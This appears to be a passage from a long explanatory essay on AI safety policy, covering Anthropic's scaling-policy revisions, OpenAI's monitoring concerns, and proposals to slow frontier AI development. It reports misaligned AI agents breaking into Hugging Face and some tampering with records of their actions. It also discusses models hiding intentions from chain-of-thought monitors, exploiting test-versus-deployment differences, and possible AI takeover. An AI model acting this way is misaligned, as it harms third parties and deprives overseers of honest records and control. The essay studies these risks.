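In both episodes, people could still fix the problem afterwards. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the gravest danger lies in cases where this isn't possible. If trial and error is enough to align AI, people will probably manage it, so research matters most for the cases where it fails. It fails if AI becomes powerful too quickly for a second attempt, if a system behaves well only until it no longer has to, or if nobody notices the problem. For example, training a model on human approval rewards it for hiding faults as well as for removing them.

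Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument the same year. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if they get it wrong. They can experiment as much as they like before that, but only on weaker systems in different circumstances.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why better tests don't easily solve this. Testing directly whether an AI would refuse a chance to seize power means giving it a real chance, which isn't safe. A fake chance is safe, but it shows only how the AI behaves when the chance is fake. So at some point people have to rely on good behaviour in safe situations carrying over to dangerous ones, without being able to learn from a failure.

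This leap recurs because each more capable generation of models has new dangerous options. The range of safe tests also shrinks, since a model that is better at hacking can turn more kinds of test into a real attack. When OpenAI tried to measure how well its models could hack, the test led to a real break-in at Hugging Face.

One reply is that people sometimes succeed at a dangerous task the first time, as with the moon landing. Carlsmith also points out that you can be confident a good friend wouldn't kill you, even though the friend has never had the opportunity. And an AI only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. But the engineers behind the moon landing understood the physics and didn't have to worry about deception. Carlsmith says AI is a harder case partly because AI systems are difficult to understand and may work against their testers.

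Another reply is that small failures will come first and teach people what to expect. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though some tried to tamper with records of their actions. People could therefore learn much of what happened by reading the agents' own reasoning. But these agents gave a warning because they acted as soon as they could. Wentworth and Yudkowsky worry most about the kind of system that would wait for a better opportunity, and such a system wouldn't have given a warning.

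Optimists also expect behaviour to change gradually, so that an AI that is safe in one situation will be mostly safe in a slightly more dangerous one. The incident is mixed evidence for this. Some agents refused to take part, while others broke into computers but kept to a rule against manipulating people. The agents hadn't abandoned all their values at once, but nobody had predicted which limits they would keep.

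Tests can also be made more like real use. Carlsmith suggests putting an AI through an enormous variety of safe situations, at computer speed, and studying exactly when it misbehaves, which is far more thorough than any examination of a human could be. But even unintended differences between tests and real use can hide a problem, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model, and a model that can tell tests from real use can exploit those differences.

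Finally, as Carlsmith notes, the first success would be evidence that the method works. But most of the danger comes before most of the evidence. Suppose people think their alignment method is equally likely to always work or to have a 50% chance of failing each time a new generation first has dangerous options. After five generations without a disaster, they can be 97% sure that the method works. But at the start they faced a 48% chance of disaster within those five generations, and more than half of that risk came with the first one.

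### Faster research and weaker sensors

OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that the company can keep releasing models and learning from each one at its present speed. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a safety standard, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

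His main technical reason is that the best way to detect bad intentions in models, monitoring their chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI avoids training the chain of thought directly, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But modern models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to train. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to compensate by monitoring activity inside the models too. For now, OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face incident by making chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory in more of its training and tests, so it relies more on a method that its chief scientist considers less and less reliable.

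The company's research is also speeding up. According to Help Net Security, its AI agents did less work than its human researchers in June 2026. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 days of work for every human day. An agent's day of work isn't equivalent to a person's, since people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But this kind of growth in research effort lets capabilities rise quickly without breaking the continuity assumption.

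Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI by building more of it. The argument can still hold if defenders get each new ability well before attackers do and can keep their own models under control. The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on whether they can keep that control.

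For iterative deployment to be safe, AI capabilities must not outgrow the safeguards in the time it takes to notice and correct a mistake, and the mistake must still be correctable at the end of that time. Capability growth is easier to predict when it is continuous, and detecting mistakes promptly shortens the time. OpenAI could also slow its research, as a driver who can't see far ahead can slow down. None of these measures helps with a mistake that is irreversible as soon as it happens. Developers have to identify in advance the steps that could cause such mistakes and decide what evidence they would need before taking them. They can't do all of that by observing how the last model behaved.

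## Anthropic's scaling policy: from promised pauses to regular risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to decide in advance which steps it would refuse to take. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, it promised to stop if it didn't have the right safeguards ready for its next models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop in February 2026.

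### A rule about when to stop

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to wait. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the 2023 promise to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

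This resembles a terminal condition, because Anthropic would proceed only where it had safeguards and could otherwise pause. Its tests were also supposed to leave a margin by showing that a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of the next level. If the company tested again after every fourfold increase, it would always do so before reaching that level.

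The rule did affect Anthropic's actions. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models wouldn't help people make biological weapons, so it activated the safeguards it called ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, credits the rule with getting many departments to work together on the safeguards. Anthropic didn't have to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

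But a terminal condition requires a known safe set, and Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. At first it promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, much as a driver in fog must be able to stop within the area they have already seen. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the factor of 6 in October 2024 because its tests weren't precise enough to support one. It dropped the promise about the next level's tests in March 2025 because dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels.

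Anthropic could rewrite its policy if the commitments became hard to meet, whereas a controller can't delete its terminal condition. The policy also had exceptions from the start. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability levels without equivalent protection.

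### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Subject | Before | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Promised, with exceptions | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
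| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | In force | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of model weights by governments | Required at a later level | Recommended to the industry |
| A written case that risks from misaligned AI researchers are acceptable | Required once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended to the industry |
| An assessment of the overall risk from the company's models | Not required | Every three to six months |

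The recommendations apply at four thresholds. Two concern AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, one AI with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and one AI that automates research. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for sabotage and for the less advanced weapons. For automated research, it writes that it alone can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

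Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise therefore applies if even one competitor close behind is careless, or if Anthropic is uncertain what its competitors are doing.

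Anthropic also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals with target dates, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal by January 2027 and reached it in October 2026.

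Anthropic publishes *Risk Reports* every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and they must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies create anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

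Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it clarified that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In May it tied the threshold for new kinds of weapons to whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists that a team would otherwise need. In July, with version 3.4, it let each report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It also promised the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to all regular staff. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

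### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company therefore can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't enough to show that it's high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped to use evidence from its thresholds to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case.

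Karnofsky argues that the old rule also distorted Anthropic's priorities. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so staff had a reason not to conclude this. He also thinks that impossible goals draw effort away from useful ones, and that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable, as they were for protecting against jailbreaks.

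Some of the safeguards were beyond any single company. The later levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes this standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet such requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

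Anthropic also expects little benefit from pausing on its own. It argues in version 3.0 that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that pausing in today's politics would make Anthropic look deluded. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

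The argument against Anthropic stopping alone depends on the world being safer with Anthropic among the leaders. One forum critic replied that caution isn't a permanent quality of a company, and that one that keeps up with a reckless rival is no longer cautious. Anthropic could answer that it still does more safety work than the rival at the same speed. That extra work is a reason to prefer Anthropic to the rival, but it doesn't show that the speed is safe.

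### Promises that people had relied on

Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for breaking a promise, but doesn't think it should have kept an unworkable rule and credits it for admitting early that it wouldn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. The exception in the second version applied only if a rival had already reached a dangerous level or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now get there first. Mowshowitz therefore regards the new commitments as statements of intent.

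Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely accepts this account of the past. Thomas says that the first version and many employees, Thomas included, made the promises sound much firmer than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. But Thomas thinks that fixed thresholds are a bad way to set safety policy and that version 3.0 is an improvement. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for this revision a year before it took effect. The promise was evidently hard to change, but Anthropic still withdrew it before it had to pause.

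Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first because they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that admits to high risk but defends the release wouldn't cause the same reaction. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more.

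Critics still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also argue that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Chris Painter of METR, the research organisation that later examined the Hugging Face incident, welcomed the reports but worried that danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm if no threshold forced a stop. The car approaching the cliff had this problem, since nothing about the road changed at its point of no return. Even a badly placed threshold can help if it forces a decision while stopping is still possible.

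### Reports that arrive with the next model

Anthropic replaced its promises to pause with regular reports that provide better information about risk. This helps only if the information arrives in time and somebody acts on it.

Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe the situation 30 days before publication, so the latest full account can be seven months old just before a new one appears. Anthropic's models change at about the same rate. In February 2026 its newest model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers Mythos 5, and the system card describing the abilities and risks of Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November.

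To reduce the gap, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, a 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so a slow determination also delays the analysis.

Careful tests take time. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. Outside reviews take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

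In version 3.4, the automated-research threshold depends partly on speed. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means growing 81-fold in that time. Measurements can confirm such a doubling only after the company has been moving that fast for a while.

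Anthropic avoided some of this delay by relying on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

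*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-month gap between reports covers as much progress as a year did before.

A delay of one model generation can be tolerable. In the earlier example of delayed corrections, measurements three rounds old made misalignment swing ever more widely. With measurements one round old, it would peak at 3.0 and then settle at 2.5, the same level as with immediate measurements. If new generations came three times as fast but reports still took as long to produce, the delay would grow from one round to three.

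The example also assumes that the company always acts on what it measures. The first policy required safeguards or a pause when a model crossed a threshold. Now Anthropic's leaders decide what to do, and outsiders can put pressure on them only if the outsiders understand the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

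### Whether a pause was ever a usable fallback

A fallback must keep the system within its limits for as long as necessary. If the limit is that Anthropic's own models cause no catastrophe, a pause could qualify, provided the models already in use stayed harmless and nobody stole the more dangerous ones. It would work even if every rival kept advancing.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic moved from the limit that its own AI must not cause a catastrophe to the limit that nobody's AI may cause one, arguing that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". People ultimately care about the second limit, but no company can ensure it by pausing on its own, so Anthropic is left without a fallback of its own. Anthropic could also break the first limit and defend this by pointing to the second.

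A fallback must also be an action that the controller will take. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But the safeguards for the later levels might have required a pause of years, which Karnofsky considered a bad idea and Williams and Freund had never thought likely. If they were right, the old policy was unsafe at those levels because it relied on a pause that Anthropic would not have made.

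Rivals can also break recursive feasibility. Suppose Anthropic plans in January to train a model, finish its safeguards by June and pause if they aren't ready. In March, a rival releases a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic can still carry out the rest of its plan, but it no longer keeps the world's total risk within the limit, and there may be no other plan that does. The shifted-plan proof fails because the next state now depends on other people's decisions too.

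When a controller has no allowed plan, engineers sometimes replace the constraint with a penalty for breaking it, called a *soft constraint*. The controller can then always find a plan, but the plan is no longer guaranteed to obey the original constraint. Version 3.0 is similar, because Anthropic can always find a permitted way forward but must explain the risk publicly.

### Two careful drivers on one road

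Planners who would each be safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose two cars 20 metres apart are approaching each other on a single-lane road, and each has just moved 4 metres. As before, each can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step. Each car's planner leaves room to stop but assumes that the other car will stand still. Each planner considers a move of 5 metres safe, because stopping afterwards takes another 10 metres and the total of 15 is less than 20. After both cars move, they are 10 metres apart and need 20 metres in total to stop.

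One careful driver can't always prevent this. Suppose the first car brakes as hard as it can from the start, while the second moves 5 metres and only then brakes. The first needs 6 metres and the second 15, for a total of 21, so they collide. If the drivers had agreed to use 10 metres each, both could have moved 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres and stopped just in time.

Engineers meet this problem when they divide a plant among several predictive controllers, and the textbook by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl has a chapter on it. If each controller minimises only its own cost, they can reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing its plan alone. Even then, they may destabilise a plant that a single controller could keep stable. One remedy is to have them all minimise a shared cost. When controllers share a limit, they can exchange plans and stay close to what they announced, or an engineer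 can give each one a fixed share, like the 10 metres of road.

Risk Reports and Roadmaps are a partial exchange of plans, but Anthropic can revise its Roadmap, so a rival can't rely on it as one controller relies on another's announced path. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors doesn't solve the problem either. If every company made the same promise, they could all keep it by being careful or by racing, because if they all raced there would be no careful competitors to match.

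Someone has to set and enforce a fixed share. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, with similar standards of evidence across countries. Those third parties would need the power to stop any developer whose argument failed, including one that had never promised to pause.

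## Slowing the frontier: waiting periods and the dispute over stopping

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

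Two developments had convinced Amodei. AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors since about the summer, and then a group of misaligned agents broke into Hugging Face, though they did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

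He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers almost nothing about alignment. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier arithmetic of errors passed from one AI generation to the next, extra time helps only if people use it to remove more of the old error or add less of the new.

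The September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of AI development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The first three would help people see what is coming, and the last two would slow development. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On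 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further features of the outline: states would mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

### Braking late in the fog

The car in the fog could see 10 metres ahead and hold a speed of 4, provided it braked at once. If it brakes one step late, it covers another 4 metres at full speed before slowing, so it needs to see 14 metres ahead instead of 10. In general, a car at speed v that reacts d steps late needs to see v(v + 1)/2 + dv metres ahead.

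| Speed | View needed, braking at once | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

If a driver can see 10 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is 4 when the driver brakes at once, 3 when braking starts one step late, and 2 when it starts two steps late. A driver who reacts one step late at speed 4 can become safe by slowing to 3, using a lamp that shows 14 metres of road, or reacting at once. These remedies can only partly replace one another. If the driver reacts ten steps late, even a speed of 1 requires a view of 11 metres, so with a 10-metre view the car cannot safely move at all.

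Slowing down doesn't make the car safe if it still can't stop within the distance the driver can see. A driver who reacts one step late and slows from 5 to 4 metres per step needs 14 metres to stop instead of 20, but can see only 10. If there is a cliff ahead, the car may still go over it, just a little later.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be like doubling v. A company moving twice as fast has to halve its reaction time to cover the same distance before it starts to brake, and it still needs more distance to stop. Nobody can fill in this table for AI development, because nobody knows how far in advance tests can detect danger. We can say whether a slowdown raises or lowers the risk, but not whether a given slowdown is enough.

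### Sixty days before a model may improve the next

Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, AI companies have long used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model could build its successor, which would build another, with no one taking part or understanding the process. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this, and he wants the law to draw a line somewhere in between.

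He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make later frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

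A wait gives people time to find a model's flaws before the model can pass them on. The company may use the model for other work in the meantime, which matters because OpenAI found some faults in its long-running model only when staff began to use it. But the wait is a fixed number of days, so if models start arriving every month, people will have to examine two or three at once.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

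StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers disagreed about its importance. One pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Another asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

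### How many days this buys

A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because the company keeps doing research with its previous model. Suppose the first generation takes 8 months to build, every generation needs the same amount of work, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it.

| Generation | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
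|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| 3 | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| 4 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

By generation 4, the company has gone through three two-month waits but is only three months behind where it would have been without them. The wait still slows progress most when progress is fastest, as it should. It adds 25% to the time between generations 1 and 2 and doubles the time between generations 3 and 4.

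In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, and that nothing advances during each wait. Anthropic then gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to the company. The second is certainly generous, since research continues with the older model during the wait.

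The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI speeds up its own development. The model allows for wide uncertainty, so each result is the median of many possible outcomes. For the 60 to 90 days, Lifland (2026) assumes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

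| Measure | What it delays | By how long | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Loss of control over Anthropic's AI | 84 days | Häggström |
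| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

None of these comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock make this point about the 60-day wait, which would add about a third of a year.

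The estimate of 2 to 3 days for the training delay looks very low, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, but the delay holds up only one training run while the company's other research continues. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are hard to reconcile if both concern Anthropic's progress towards dangerous AI. If that progress slips by only three days, Anthropic's lead there shrinks by three days, although it may have a weaker product to sell for six weeks.

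Counting days of delay also leaves out the main purpose of the postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the postponement could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay dangerous capabilities at all, but nobody has estimated that benefit.

#### Capping the computers instead

A company could instead limit how much of its computing power goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts this research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, which gives it more to sell. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an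 AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and favors combining the two if politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, but a waiting period has a larger effect in the long run.

Both depend on someone checking compliance. A company could keep its newest model out of its official research but use it on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, requires audited reports of how companies use their computing power. Such reports would also help answer the reader who wondered whether Anthropic's pause was real.

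### The case for stopping the car

Before Amodei wrote either essay, Häggström gave a talk in April 2026, posted as *The fog is thick*, that compared AI development to driving in fog with a precipice possibly nearby. After the September essay, he gave a more specific version in which you are driving at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, you can hardly see your hand in front of you, and Amodei proposes slowing to 50. When Amodei offered a 14-day waiting period in the November essay, Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, changed the 50 to 85.

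The car that hit the lorry could slow by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 52 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 46 from 85 and 16 from 50. If the driver can see only 1 metre ahead, all three speeds are far too high. The highest safe speed is about 12 km/h for a driver who reacts instantly, and 6 km/h for one who takes half a second. So the fog by itself requires the driver to slow to a crawl, and to stop only if they see nothing or react too slowly for any speed to be safe.

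Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much people can foresee. Amodei believes that people can reduce the risks to a very low level by building carefully. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, because he doesn't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, whose argument about corrigibility appeared earlier, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

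If AI research stops, the supply of computing power may keep growing. Suppose research halts for a year while the number of available AI chips doubles every six months. The first model after the halt could then use four times as much computing power as the last one before it, so people would face one large step instead of two smaller ones. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed of progress to how well society is coping, though he complains that nobody has worked out what that means in practice.

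Others fear that AI development, once halted, might never restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this unconvincing because people are unlikely to forget forever about something so useful. She compares it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. This is a good answer to that fear, but it doesn't address Leicht's worry about the conditions after a restart. Those conditions depend on what else stops, since a halt that also covered AI chip production would leave a smaller backlog than one that covered only training.

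Even then, a halt is a safe state only on the conditions given earlier: existing models stay harmless and nobody else carries on.

### Stopping alone

Häggström thinks that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He argues that if you are on track to destroy the world, you should take any chance to delay that. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and wrote a post against it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA under which safety-minded companies must stop even if the race goes on without them, their employees should quit, and a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others don't.

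Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail and leave people needing Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies that care about alignment widen their lead as much as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and spend it making one AI as safe as possible. They release that AI at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. If most of the good outcomes come from Plan C, a campaign that removes the careful companies from the race could do more harm than good.

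Plan C includes a halt, but at the point where stopping is hardest. The companies would have to recognise the critical moment in advance, while developing AI as fast as they can towards a danger threshold nobody can locate. They would then have to trust one another when they had the most to gain from cheating. If they stop one step late, they will already have used up the lead that was supposed to give them time to pause.

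Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that Plan C violates a principle Alexander used to defend, which is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing ahead because you are the good side fails this test, since the other side can give the same reason. The two careful drivers on the single-lane road had the same problem. Buterin also sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly trying to dominate.

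*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander insists that he also wants a bargain that benefits everyone. He would like a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might not agree.

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A will probably fail, which he calls Alexander's best point. But he thinks reasonable forms of SURA probably help even with Plan C, because people who leave AI companies and explain why can raise the alarm effectively, and because every advance by a careful company uses up time that everyone needs. He also puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something that might kill everyone.

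#### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

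A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post gives a way to compare the choices. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic races, but only 60% if it drops out and its rivals race without it. Stopping for good is then worse than racing if nobody follows. If we also assume a 95% chance of a good outcome when everyone stops, stopping for good beats racing as long as the chance that others follow is above 57%. With Irving's pause, the company rejoins the race if nobody follows. If the lost ground reduces the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 75%, the pause beats racing as long as the chance that others follow is above 25%.

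These percentages are invented, and critics of Anthropic would dispute the 80% first. The comparison still shows why it matters whether a pause can end. It also shows the weakness of a pause that ends when rivals carry on, which isn't a fallback in the engineers' sense and can help create one only by getting others to stop.

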